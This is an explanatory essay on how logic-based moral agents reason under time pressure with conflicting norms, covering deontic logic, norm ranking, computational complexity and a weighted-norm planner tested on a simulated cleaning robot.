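# Moral decisions under a deadline: anytime and time-bounded reasoning with conflicting norms

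## Why time matters when an agent reasons about norms

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to give robots and other artificial agents the ability to reason morally. In one of its main approaches, the designer gives the agent explicit rules, or norms, such as "do not injure people", and the agent computes which of its possible actions best complies with them. That computation can take longer than the situation allows, especially when the rules conflict and no action satisfies them all. *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics* (Kasenberg, 2019) names this difficulty after a character in the television comedy *The Good Place*, an ethicist who reasons through the moral implications of every decision. Chidi ends up in the bad afterlife because he never decided in time to do much good and his indecision alienated the people around him. Kasenberg, who had built moral planners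 for robots at Tufts University, included his own work as an example of the problem, since his planner could take hours to pick an action when it had seven or eight norms.

His simplest example involves no moral difficulty. A car turns a corner and someone is walking across the street directly ahead. Driving straight on will hit them, and swerving avoids the accident at minimal risk to anyone. Most people would swerve almost at once. A system that must first examine the moral consequences of every possible course of action will also decide to swerve, but by then the car may already have hit the pedestrian. The car keeps going straight while the system computes, so deliberating amounts in practice to choosing the one option that everybody agrees is wrong. A better moral theory would not help, because the theory already gives the right answer.

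The other example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five railroad workers unless a bystander flips a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers usually present this as a choice between two options with no time limit. Kasenberg added time pressure by varying the trolley's distance. If the trolley is very close or very fast, nobody has time to make any decision, and the five die. If it is many miles away, there is hardly a dilemma, because the bystander can walk over to the workers and tell them to get off the tracks. Between these extremes, the bystander has to divide limited time between weighing one death against five and looking for a way to save everyone. Deciding how to divide the time also uses some of it.

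A real trolley case is also rarely a choice between just two options, as it is in the textbook version. Someone who sees the trolley coming cannot know that shouting, or throwing something heavy onto the track, would fail. Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues had already described such situations in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). In a moral quasi-dilemma, every course of action the agent is immediately aware of breaks some moral requirement, but one that breaks none may exist. The agent can confirm that it exists only by finding it, and can rule it out only by searching every possible plan. Such an exhaustive search is generally not feasible.

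Kasenberg and colleagues' version of the trolley case puts the agent in the cockpit of a train. The brakes have failed, the junction is about ten seconds away, and the cockpit may be full of buttons and levers that the agent has never tried. The agent has reason to look for a third option, because if it treats a solvable quasi-dilemma as a true dilemma, it is certain to break a requirement that it could have kept. But using up all the time in search of a perfect solution may be worse than taking the lesser evil. Kasenberg and colleagues concluded that the agent should usually search for as long as it can, and stop with enough time left to carry out the least immoral action found so far. If throwing the switch takes two seconds, the agent has about eight seconds to search. Trying things out is riskier than thinking them through, since an unknown lever may make matters worse, although some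 harmless attempts, such as yelling and waving at the workers, may even be obligatory. The paper presented this as a requirement for future systems and offered no algorithm that meets it. Kasenberg admitted in his essay that none of these ideas had yet entered his own technical work.

### What a deadline asks for

The train and the car put different demands on an agent, and neither demand is the one that exhaustive reasoning meets.

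The goal of exhaustive reasoning is an optimal answer, meaning an action that no other available action beats by the agent's own standard. Computer scientists call an algorithm exact if it guarantees such an answer. The guarantee does not cover how long the algorithm will take to find it.

In the train case, the agent must answer by a fixed time. It knows roughly how long it has and can plan its reasoning to fill that time. A procedure that receives its time allowance in advance is called a contract algorithm. Given ten seconds, it might spend nine on preparation. This is sensible if the ten seconds are certain, but an interruption after five could leave the agent without an answer.

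With the pedestrian, the agent may not know how long it has, because the person might speed up, stop or turn back. It needs an answer ready whenever it has to act, so its procedure must find some answer early and replace it as it finds better ones. This is what "anytime algorithm" usually means.

A method can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. The rule "always brake" gives an instant answer at any moment, but the answer may be terrible. An exact algorithm may solve a tiny problem in a millisecond, which is fast enough for any deadline that matters. Approximate algorithms guarantee the quality of their answer by keeping it within a provable distance of the optimum, but that distance can be large. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes a hypothetical dilemma whose best solution has a moral value of 100, while the best approximation reaches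 only 50. The mathematics doesn't settle whether 50 is good enough, because that is a moral question.

### Norms and norm conflicts

Here, a norm is an explicit rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, define it as a judgment that some behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, often only in a particular context. In their running example, a woman named Karli tells an AI agent, "Do not share my medical records." After marrying, she adds that the agent may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. After having children, she adds that it must share her health conditions with them.

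The first and last of Karli's instructions conflict in a strict sense, because the agent cannot both keep her records from everyone and inform her children. The permission concerning her husband is a milder case. It contradicts the original ban as a verdict on the same act, yet an agent that tells the husband nothing violates neither. Olson and colleagues count both as conflicts. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, used the strict sense, which they took from the philosopher Lou Goble. Two obligations φ and ψ conflict when

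O φ and O ψ and not ◇(φ and ψ),

where O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". An agent in this position will break a norm whatever it does, and its remaining task is to decide which. *Norm conflict* has this strict meaning below.

Under this definition, whether two norms conflict depends on what is possible in the agent's situation. A vacuum-cleaning robot can follow both "keep the rooms clean" and "do not get damaged" until somebody drops a glass on the floor, leaving shards that would damage the robot. The agent cannot detect this conflict from the wording of the norms alone. It has to work out what it can and cannot do in its present surroundings, which is a large part of why reasoning about norms takes time.

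An agent is logic-based if it stores its norms as formulas that people can inspect and the agent can cite. Drawing on how people deal with blame, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued for this design on the grounds that an agent that has to justify itself must be able to cite the norm it followed and its reason for breaking another. They also wanted norms that apply only in the right context and that an agent can learn from a single spoken instruction. An agent that only learns to maximise a numerical reward has no explicit norms to consult, so it cannot tell which normative alternatives a situation contains. The logical approach is still in active use. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) describes deontic logics, the logics of obligation and permission, as the principal tool for formalising norms. Olson and colleagues add a newer argument for explicit rules, namely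 that large language models converse well but are open to manipulation and have no theoretical foundation for normative reasoning.

### Temporal logic, decision processes and automata

Many norms concern the course of events over time, and ordinary propositional logic has no way to express "always" or "until". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds four main operators: X ("at the next step"), F ("at some future step"), G ("at every step from now on") and U ("until"). A formula is true or false of an endless sequence of moments, where each moment is a list of the basic facts that hold at it. Two of the vacuum robot's norms, reduced to the case of a single human, look like this:

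- "Never let the human come to harm": G ¬injured
- "Do not talk to the human while the human is talking": G (¬robotTalks U ¬humanTalks)

The sign ¬ means "not". The second formula requires that, at every moment, the robot stays silent until the human is no longer talking. In LTL, "until" implies that the awaited event does happen, so if the human talked forever, the norm would count as broken even if the robot never spoke. A designer who writes a norm as a formula has to decide details like this, and the agent will follow the formula even where the designer meant something slightly different.

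The formulas describe what ought to happen. For what can happen, Kasenberg and Scheutz used a Markov decision process (MDP), because purely logical methods typically assume that every action has a certain result, and a robot's actions do not. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability with which each action leads from one state to another. The pedestrian example fits into three states, with probabilities invented for illustration:

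| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead (person in front of the car) | swerve | Past with probability 0.99, Hit with probability 0.01 |
| Ahead | drive on | Hit with probability 1 |
| Past (car has gone by safely) | drive on | Past with probability 1 |
| Hit (car has struck the person) | stop | Hit with probability 1 |

A labelling connects the model to the logic by listing the basic facts that hold in each state. Here "injured" holds only in Hit. A policy picks an action for each state (or, more generally, for each history of states). A policy of swerving in Ahead satisfies G ¬injured with probability 0.99, while a policy of driving on satisfies it with probability 0.

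This model leaves out the passage of time, which causes the problem in the essay. The state Ahead lasts until the agent chooses an action, so the agent could think for a year and still swerve in time. A designer can represent the deadline by splitting Ahead into "three seconds left", "two seconds left" and so on, with "keep thinking" as an action that leads from each to the next. But the enlarged model takes longer to solve. Kasenberg made the same complaint about the economist Herbert Simon's first approach to limited rationality, which added the resources used to process information to the standard models of choice. In Kasenberg's view, this helps an economist describe the decision from outside but gives the agent making it a slightly harder calculation.

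Finally, the agent needs a memory of whether it has broken a norm. Suppose an ambulance takes the injured person away and the street is clear again. The world now looks as it did before the accident, yet the agent has broken its norm. An automaton, a finite machine that changes state according to the facts holding at each moment, can keep this record. For G ¬injured it needs two states, *kept* and *broken*. It starts in *kept* and moves permanently to *broken* the first time "injured" is true. Norms with "eventually" or "until" need a more elaborate test, because there may be no single moment that settles whether the agent has complied. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore used deterministic Rabin automata, which accept or reject an endless sequence according to which of their states recur forever and which occur only finitely often.

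To plan with the norm, the agent runs the automaton alongside the MDP and treats each pair, such as (Ahead, *kept*), as one state of a larger product model. Three world states and two automaton states give six pairs. A second norm with a two-state automaton raises the number to twelve, and a third such norm raises it to twenty-four.

### Exponential growth and the complexity classes

Stenseke explains this kind of growth with a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately may taste dreadful together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. One ingredient allows 1 salad, two allow 3, three allow 7, and *n* allow 2ⁿ − 1. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to taste at one per second. Faster hardware helps little. At a billion salads per second, fifty ingredients take 13 days, but sixty take about 37 years.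 (The paper's figure of 37 billion years is an error.) Norms multiply the agent's work in the same way, because each norm whose automaton has two or more states at least doubles the number of pairs in the product model.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, and three of its terms recur in the literature on norms.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of size 30, *n*² is 900, while 2ⁿ is about a billion. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time method exists for it.

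NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method, but nobody has proved it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Memory can be reused, so a problem can fit in a small memory and still need exponentially many steps. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and are at least as hard as anything in NP. Many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete. So is the problem of deciding whether any sequence of events could make a given LTL formula true, although Stenseke notes that it drops to NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP) for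 some restricted sets of operators. Checking whether an agent's norms are jointly consistent is a problem of this form.

Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion depends on reading "perfect" as exact and judging each problem by its worst case, and he is open about both choices. But complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, so they don't determine whether an agent will meet a particular deadline. A method that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use. An exponential search through the combinations of four actions has only fifteen cases, which takes a computer no noticeable time, and even Kasenberg's planner ran quickly in toy environments with three or four norms.

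## How conflicting norms are represented and ranked

An agent whose norms conflict can't obey all of them, but it should still be able to work out the rest of its duties. Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, prevents this because a single norm conflict makes every action obligatory, a result known as normative explosion. Before an agent can rank its norms, it needs a way to stop a conflict between them from having this effect.

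A small example will serve to compare the methods. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes a robot that has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. It may knock people off the bridge as it passes, and people who fall into the river drown unless the robot rescues them. Suppose that someone is in the water and the robot can reach them in time only by pushing another person off the bridge. It can pull both people out afterwards, but the package will be late. If the robot waits for the bridge to clear, the package arrives on time and the first person drowns. Counting punctual delivery as a norm, the robot has three:

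- rescue anyone in the water
- do not push anyone off the bridge
- deliver the package on time

Pushing through keeps the first norm and breaks the other two. Waiting does the reverse.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to classical logic, together with some principles that sound harmless. Goble (2013), in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, lists four as its core:

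- Aggregation: if O A and O B, then O (A and B).
- Distribution: if O A, and A cannot happen without B, then O B.
- Ought implies can: if O A, then ◇A.
- No opposed obligations: if O A, then not O ¬A.

The robot's first two norms conflict in the strict sense of Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009). From this conflict, one can prove in three steps that the robot ought to sink the package in the river. The sign □ means "necessarily".

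| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O rescue | norm |
| 2 | O ¬push | norm |
| 3 | not ◇(rescue and ¬push) | the situation on the bridge |
| 4 | O (rescue and ¬push) | steps 1 and 2, by aggregation |
| 5 | □((rescue and ¬push) → sink) | step 3, because in classical logic the impossible implies anything |
| 6 | O sink | steps 4 and 5, by distribution |

The proof does not depend on what "sink" means. The same steps prove that the robot ought not to sink the package and that it ought to do anything else, so its norms no longer give it any guidance.

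The proof does not use the last two principles on Goble's list, which cause a different problem by making norm conflicts logically impossible. By "ought implies can", step 4 means that the robot can rescue without pushing, which contradicts step 3. The ban on opposed obligations also leads to a contradiction. Rescuing requires pushing, so distribution turns O rescue into O push, and the robot already has O ¬push. A designer who wants to represent the robot's situation has to give up some of these principles.

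### What each repair gives up

The philosopher E. J. Lemmon proposed in 1962 to drop "ought implies can", which also removes the ban on opposed obligations. Conflicts then become consistent, but explosion remains because its proof uses neither principle. To prevent it, a logician has to weaken aggregation, distribution or the underlying classical logic.

Each of these changes also blocks some ordinary reasoning. Goble measures the loss with a set of everyday inferences, three of which are enough to distinguish the main proposals. In the first, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and he ought not to fight, so he ought to perform alternative service. In the second, Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song, so he ought to tell a joke. In the third, Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, but he also ought to volunteer with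 the homeless and not pay federal taxes. Although his duties conflict over the taxes, it still seems to follow that he ought to register and that he ought to volunteer.

| Change to the logic | Does it stop explosion? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "ought implies can" and the ban on opposed obligations | No | Conflicts are consistent, but everything is obligatory |
| Drop aggregation | Yes | The Smith inference |
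| Aggregate only what the agent can do together | No | Everything possible becomes obligatory |
| Drop distribution | Yes | All three inferences |
| Distribute only from obligations with no opposite | Yes | The Roberts inference; Smith and Jones need an added premise |
| Drop the rule that a contradiction implies everything | Yes | The Smith inference |
| Restrict which logically equivalent formulas can replace each other | Yes | "Ought A" no longer implies "ought A or B" |

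Limiting aggregation to compatible obligations does not solve the problem, as the bridge example shows. Rescuing requires pushing, so not pushing requires not rescuing, and distribution turns O ¬push into O ¬rescue. Distribution also lets the robot add an alternative to any obligation, which gives O (rescue or sink) and O (¬rescue or sink). Sinking the package satisfies both, so even the limited rule lets the robot combine them, and the combination is logically equivalent to "sink".

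Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan blocked this by controlling the order of the steps. In their two-phase logic, the agent first combines compatible obligations and only then draws consequences from the result. The proof about sinking the package fails because it has to combine obligations after weakening them. The Smith inference still works because Smith's two duties are compatible from the start.

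Goble proposed restricting distribution to obligations that have no direct opposite. The 2009 article presented a new logic that met all three of its criteria of adequacy. In the 2013 chapter, he admits that he was more optimistic about these systems then. The Roberts case shows the problem, because once the duties clash over taxes, the logic can't derive both of the duties that nobody disputes. Restricting the replacement of equivalent formulas handles every test case in the chapter, but Goble concedes that this system has no formal semantics so far and seems ad hoc. A robot's designer would have to decide in advance which rewordings of a norm count as the same norm.

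Kasenberg and Scheutz responded to these difficulties by having the agent work out which of its norms it can obey together in its current context. They did not look for axioms that hold in every conflict.

### Keeping as many norms as possible

A maximal consistent subset is a set of norms that the agent can satisfy together, where adding any of its other norms would create a conflict. The bridge case has two such subsets. One contains only "rescue", and the other contains "do not push" and "deliver on time". To find them, the robot needs people to supply only the norms and a model of what is possible.

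A cautious agent accepts as obligatory only what follows from every such subset. The robot must therefore either rescue the person or both refrain from pushing and deliver on time. It is no longer obliged to sink the package, and it is forbidden to stand idle while the person drowns and the package is late. But it still has to choose between pushing and waiting.

It could break the tie by choosing the larger subset, and it would then wait, because two norms outnumber one. But this makes the result depend on how the designer divided up the rules. If the designer had written "keep people alive" and "get people out of the water" as two norms, the count would have been two against two.

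The number of subsets can also become a problem. An agent might have two norms for each of ten doors, one requiring it to keep the door open and the other requiring it to keep the door shut. If the doors don't affect one another, each maximal consistent subset contains exactly one norm from each pair, so the twenty norms have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such subsets. Each additional door doubles the number.

### Horty's prioritised defaults

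The philosopher John Horty represents norms as default rules, which lead from a fact to an obligation unless something stronger interferes. People supply the rules and, where they can, a priority order among them. Leaving the package aside, Dargasz's example has two rules:

- δ₁: if someone is in the water, rescue them
- δ₂: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them

The robot looks for a stable set of rules. A rule belongs in the set if its condition is true, the conclusions already in the set do not contradict it, and no higher-priority rule with a true condition opposes it. Suppose δ₁ has priority. Both rules' conditions are true, but the robot cannot satisfy both rules. The set containing only δ₁ is stable because no higher-priority rule opposes δ₁, and δ₂ is excluded because it has lower priority and contradicts δ₁'s conclusion. The set containing only δ₂ is not stable, because δ₁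 opposes δ₂ and has higher priority. The set with both rules fails because its conclusions are incompatible. The robot therefore ought to push through and rescue the person. If δ₂ had priority, the robot ought to wait. Without any priority, each rule would form a stable set by itself, and the robot would again have two answers.

People would include the package by adding a third rule for punctual delivery and ranking it below rescue, without having to say how far below.

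Dargasz built this kind of reasoning into a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns behaviour by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent learns its rules and priorities separately, using the verdicts of a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the corresponding rule. It learns which rule should take priority from feedback on how it handled a conflict. People therefore don't have to write a complete ranking in advance, but someone has to judge enough cases to fill the gaps.

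In the prototype, a rule-based program acted as the judge. The successful tests show that the agent can learn a ranking from a judge who follows fixed rules, but real stakeholders may disagree or change their minds between cases. The thesis also discusses the objection that such an agent neglects consequences and their probabilities. The rule δ₁ has the same priority whether the rescue is nearly certain to succeed or nearly hopeless.

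### Strict rankings and weights

With a lexicographic ranking, the agent compares options on the highest norm first and consults the next norm only if the options tie. If people rank rescue above not pushing, and both above punctuality, the robot pushes through, even if it is carrying a thousand packages that would all be late. If people rank "do not push" highest, the robot waits, however many people are in the water. People need to supply only an order, which they can often give with more confidence than numbers.

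Such an order becomes harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. If the highest norm is never to push anyone, an option with a one-in-a-million chance of pushing someone ranks below an option with no such chance, even if the second option is certain to break every other norm.

Numerical weights allow trade-offs. The agent adds up the weights of the norms that each option breaks and takes the option with the smallest total. Suppose people give rescue a weight of 10, not pushing 8 and punctuality 1. Pushing through has a total of 8 + 1 = 9 and waiting has a total of 10, so the robot rescues the person. If punctuality has a weight of 3 instead, the total for pushing through rises to 11, and the robot lets the person drown because a rescue would also make its package late. People who set the weights may well agree with each number and still reject this result, so they also have to consider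 which combinations of lesser norms should be able to outweigh a greater one.

Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the robot always puts rescue first. If the weights keep doubling, ten norms need a top weight of 512. This works only if the agent can break each norm at most once, because five late packages at a weight of 1 each would outweigh a rescue at 4.

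Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed combining the two methods. Within the highest priority class, their agent keeps the consistent subset of norms with the greatest total weight. Weights settle only conflicts between norms with equal or incomparable priority, although for their cleaning robot they used weights alone. They also state the effect of priority as the logical principle that if φ and ψ conflict and ψ is stronger, the agent is permitted not to do φ. This would not work as an axiom of standard deontic logic, where "permitted not to do φ" means "not obliged to do φ", which contradicts the assumption that φ is one of the conflicting obligations. The principle makes sense as an instruction to withdraw the weaker obligation.

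### Norms that nobody can rank

All of these methods reach a decision because somebody has said which norm matters more. W. D. Ross gave an easy case in 1930. Someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could help the victims of a serious accident only by breaking the promise. Ross called both duties prima facie, meaning that each is a real duty but a weightier one can override it. All things considered, the person ought to help the victims.

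In other cases neither duty overrides the other. Ruth Barcan Marcus described an agent who can save only one of two twins and has an equally strong duty to save each. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt bound both to join the Free French forces and to stay with his mother, duties usually considered too different to compare.

A small change can distinguish equal duties from incomparable ones. If the two duties are exactly equal, any extra reason on one side should decide the choice, such as a slightly better chance of reaching one twin. If they are incomparable, a small extra reason may not decide it. The student's dilemma would hardly disappear if the army offered him slightly better equipment. A system of weights can represent the twins' case by giving both duties the same number, but it cannot represent the student's case by assigning numbers to his duties.

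One common answer is that the agent must then fulfil at least one of the duties. The agent must save one of the twins, but is not obliged to save either one in particular. Goble describes a method that produces this answer from an incomplete ranking. The agent considers every way of completing the ranking into a strict order. For each order, it goes down the list and keeps every norm that is compatible with those already kept. An action is obligatory if it follows from the kept norms under every order.

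Goble's example concerns an agent with missions to Amsterdam, Barcelona, Cairo and Dublin. Dublin has priority over the others, which rank equally. The agent can combine Dublin with Amsterdam or with Barcelona, and no other combination is possible. The three equal missions can be ordered in six ways, always after Dublin. Cairo is ruled out in every order, even when it comes second, because it is incompatible with Dublin. Amsterdam is kept in some orders and Barcelona in the rest. The agent must therefore go to Dublin and to either Amsterdam or Barcelona.

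On the bridge, suppose people rank both rescue and not pushing above punctuality but decline to rank rescue against not pushing. One completed order keeps only the rescue, and the other keeps "do not push" and "deliver on time". The robot may follow either, but it may not do nothing. This method requires the least from people, who supply only the comparisons they are confident about, but it doesn't determine which option the robot should take. Goble sets aside how an agent should choose in such a conflict, and a robot with a few seconds left needs some rule, even if it is to pick at random.

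### How the ranking affects computing time

A strict order settles the moral question and also makes the search much shorter. In the ten-door example, an agent with a strict order over its twenty norms doesn't have to list the 1,024 subsets. It goes through the norms from the top and keeps each one that is compatible with those it has already kept. This procedure finds the lexicographically best subset in twenty compatibility checks.

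This shortcut can fail when norms have weights. Suppose a norm of weight 5 conflicts with each of two norms of weight 3, which are compatible with each other. Starting from the heaviest norm gives a total of 5, but choosing the other two gives 6. Finding the heaviest compatible set is NP-hard even if norms conflict only in pairs, because it is the same task as finding the heaviest set of points in a network where no two chosen points are joined.

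Reasoning can take even longer when norms are incomparable and the agent wants to know what is obligatory under every completed order. Ten unranked norms have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Many of these orders lead to the same subset, so a good algorithm doesn't have to try them all, but the door example shows that there can also be very many different subsets.

The compatibility checks also take time. If norms can be arbitrary formulas of propositional logic, testing whether the agent can satisfy a set of them together is already NP-complete. Checking whether a conclusion follows from every maximal consistent subset is probably harder. To confirm that one subset is a counterexample, the agent has to show that it is consistent, that no other norm can be added without making it inconsistent, and that the conclusion does not follow from it. Each of these steps is itself a hard problem. Such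 questions belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains NP and is probably larger.

Xin Sun and Livio Robaldo obtained similar results in 2017 for input/output logic, a family of systems that represents each norm as a condition paired with an obligation. The agent inputs the facts and gets its obligations as output. They found that the main decision problems are coNP-hard and lie within the second level of the hierarchy. (A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly.) These are worst-case results for norms that can use any propositional formula. Reasoning can be much faster in more restricted languages.

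### Norms that people add and override over time

A ranking fixed in advance does not suit an assistant whose owner keeps giving it new instructions, so Olson and colleagues developed a calculus that prioritizes instructions by comparing when the owner gave them and how much they cover. This works without anyone supplying weights or a ranking, but someone must still choose what the agent assumes about actions that no instruction mentions. Olson and colleagues suggest treating these actions as forbidden for sensitive matters such as personal data, and as allowed for simple acts such as walking.

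Under the central rule, a permission survives a prohibition only if the prohibition came earlier and is at least as broad. Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions therefore makes an exception to her earlier ban on sharing medical records. If she later repeats the general ban, the exception disappears. A narrow prohibition limits a broad permission regardless of which came first. The same holds if the two only partly overlap, so an agent that may share Karli's records but must not upset her husband may not share them when doing so would upset him. Olson and colleagues prove that the calculus never classifies the same act as both permissible and impermissible.

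They tested it in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that stores people's preferences and answers questions about those preferences while following their privacy instructions. SocialBot gave the correct reply in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues, which covered every type of conflict in the paper's classification. The researchers had written the correct replies themselves, and the only action involved was sharing preferences. The result shows that the program applies the rules as intended. It would take a different experiment to find out whether people want their instructions interpreted this way.

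The calculus also covers less than the other methods. It works with only one person's norms at a time and treats obligations as permissions. For example, "you must share my health conditions with my children" allows the agent to share them but gives it no reason to do so. The calculus also cannot weigh two duties to act against each other.

On the bridge, a robot using these rules would wait. Pushing one person to rescue another falls under both the permission to rescue and the prohibition on pushing. The two rules overlap, but neither is a special case of the other, so the prohibition takes priority. Favoring prohibitions is sensible for private information, where keeping quiet usually does little harm, but here it lets someone drown. The owner could prevent that by adding, "You may push someone off the bridge if you need to in order to rescue someone else." The exception would hold until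 the owner next told the robot not to push people off the bridge.

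## Planning to break the norms as little as possible

The robot on the bridge only had to rank two options. A household robot has far more possible courses of action, and chance affects how each one turns out, so it has to find the good ones before it can rank them. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a planner for this task. A designer gives it a set of norms, each written as an LTL formula with a numerical weight, and a Markov decision process that describes the robot's surroundings. The planner computes a policy that breaks the norms as little as possible.

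Earlier planners for LTL goals computed the policy most likely to make the formula true. This works when the goal is achievable, but when norms conflict, every policy has zero probability of satisfying them all. A robot that constantly breaks every norm then gets the same score as one whose only violation is leaving a crumb on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore needed a measure of how badly a policy breaks the norms.

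### How the planner works

The planner lets the robot suspend a norm for a moment. At every step the robot picks an ordinary action, such as vacuuming or moving east, and chooses whether to *keep* or *suspend* each norm. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the current facts and moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was, as though the moment had never happened, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

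Suspension keeps a norm such as G ¬injured in force after an injury. The robot is penalized for the moment of the injury, but the norm's automaton stays in *kept*. Without suspension, a single injury would move the automaton to *broken* permanently, and the norm would then give the robot no reason to prevent a second.

The violation cost of a whole course of events is the discounted sum of these payments:

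violation cost = Σ γᵗ · W(t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here W(t) is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step t. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later weights count for less. With γ = 0.99, a weight of 100 counts as 99 one step later and as about 37 a hundred steps later. Discounting keeps the sum finite even if the robot suspends a norm forever. A weight of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

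A companion paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), defines the same quantity without mentioning automata. For each norm, it takes the smallest discounted number of moments one would have to delete from the record so that the remaining moments satisfy the norm. The total is the weighted sum of these numbers over all norms. This measures the wrongness of a violation by how long it lasts, so an injury that lasts ten steps counts nearly ten times as much as one that lasts a single step. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that real moral norms probably don't work this way.

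The planner then builds the product model, in which an action is now an ordinary action together with a keep-or-suspend setting for each norm.

Adding up penalties is not enough for norms that require something to happen eventually. Suppose the robot must eventually return to its dock (F docked). It does not break this norm at any one moment, so it could put off docking for ever without a penalty. To prevent this, the planner looks for end components that meet the acceptance conditions of the automata. An end component is a set of states and permitted actions within which the robot can stay for ever and get from any state to any other. The planner gives the maximum penalty to every state from which the robot cannot reach an end component that meets the conditions.

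A drawback of this safeguard is that suspending a norm can excuse a moment when something forbidden happens, but it cannot make a required event happen. If somebody has removed the dock, no combination of settings makes F docked true. By the planner's definitions, every state then has the maximum cost, so the robot also loses guidance on all its other norms. The four norms in the published tests all begin with "always", so this problem did not arise in them.

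The planner calculates the costs by value iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes. It gives every state a provisional cost and then improves these costs in repeated sweeps through the model. The companion paper's version of the calculation amounts to this equation:

V(x) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over k of [W(k) + γ · V(x′)]

The product state x consists of the world state s and the states of the automata. The robot picks an action a, the world moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the robot then picks the settings k, which add a penalty of W(k) and lead to the new product state x′. The sum runs over all possible outcomes s′. In each sweep, the planner puts its current estimates into the right-hand side and gets better ones on the left.

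The planner looks for the actions that break the norms least, first inside each accepting end component and then in the rest of the model. Inside a component, these actions may never reach a state that the robot must keep revisiting for the automata to accept. One solution is for the robot to take a random permitted action now and then. Kasenberg and Scheutz got better results by restricting the component to the actions that break the norms least and searching what was left for end components again, which solved the problem in every environment they tried.

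The robot does all of this before it first moves. While acting, it only has to work out which product state it is in, which it does by rereading its history. In the original planner, the settings are part of the action, so the robot chooses them before it knows the outcome. It may intend to keep the norm against injuries and then break it through bad luck. After each step, it therefore chooses all its past settings again, based on what has happened. It picks the combination of settings with the lowest sum of past cost and expected future cost, ignoring any that leaves an automaton stuck. It stores the lowest-cost way of reaching each candidate state, so the time per step does not grow with the length of the history.

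### The four cleaning scenarios

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with one human. The robot has a limited battery, which it can recharge at a dock, and a limited stock of "health", which it cannot restore. At each step the human normally changes rooms with probability 0.125 and makes a mess with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99, and the four norms have these weights:

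- keep all rooms clean: 1
- do not get damaged: 200
- do not injure humans or let them come to injury: 40,000
- do not talk to humans while they are speaking: 5

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully satisfy because the human keeps making messes. If its battery runs out, it can never clean again. The robot therefore vacuums for as long as it can and then suspends the norm while it recharges, because a short suspension violates the norm less than a permanent one.

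The second scenario adds the norm against damage and a puddle that would harm the robot if vacuumed. The puddle evaporates in three steps. Waiting has a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 and vacuuming has a cost of 200, so the robot waits and cleans up any new messes in the other room in the meantime. Value iteration calculates the cost of waiting by working backwards from a dry floor, which has a cost of 0 if we ignore new messes. The first sweep gives the correct cost for a puddle that will be gone in one step, which is 1. The second gives 1 + 0.99 · 1 = 1.99 for two steps, and the third gives 1 + 0.99 · 1.99 = 2.9701 for three.

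In the third scenario, broken glass on the floor damages the robot if the robot vacuums it and injures the human each time they enter the room. The robot cannot warn them. Ignoring the glass for a single step costs at least 1 + 40,000 · 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

The fourth scenario gives the robot all four norms and the ability to warn the human. The robot needs one step to reach the human, who is still on the phone by then with probability 0.8. After the warning, the human can step around the glass safely, so the robot can leave it on the floor forever. The expected cost is 5 · 0.99 · 0.8 for the interruption plus 1/(1 − 0.99) for the permanently dirty floor, or 103.96. This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

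### What the weights and the discount imply

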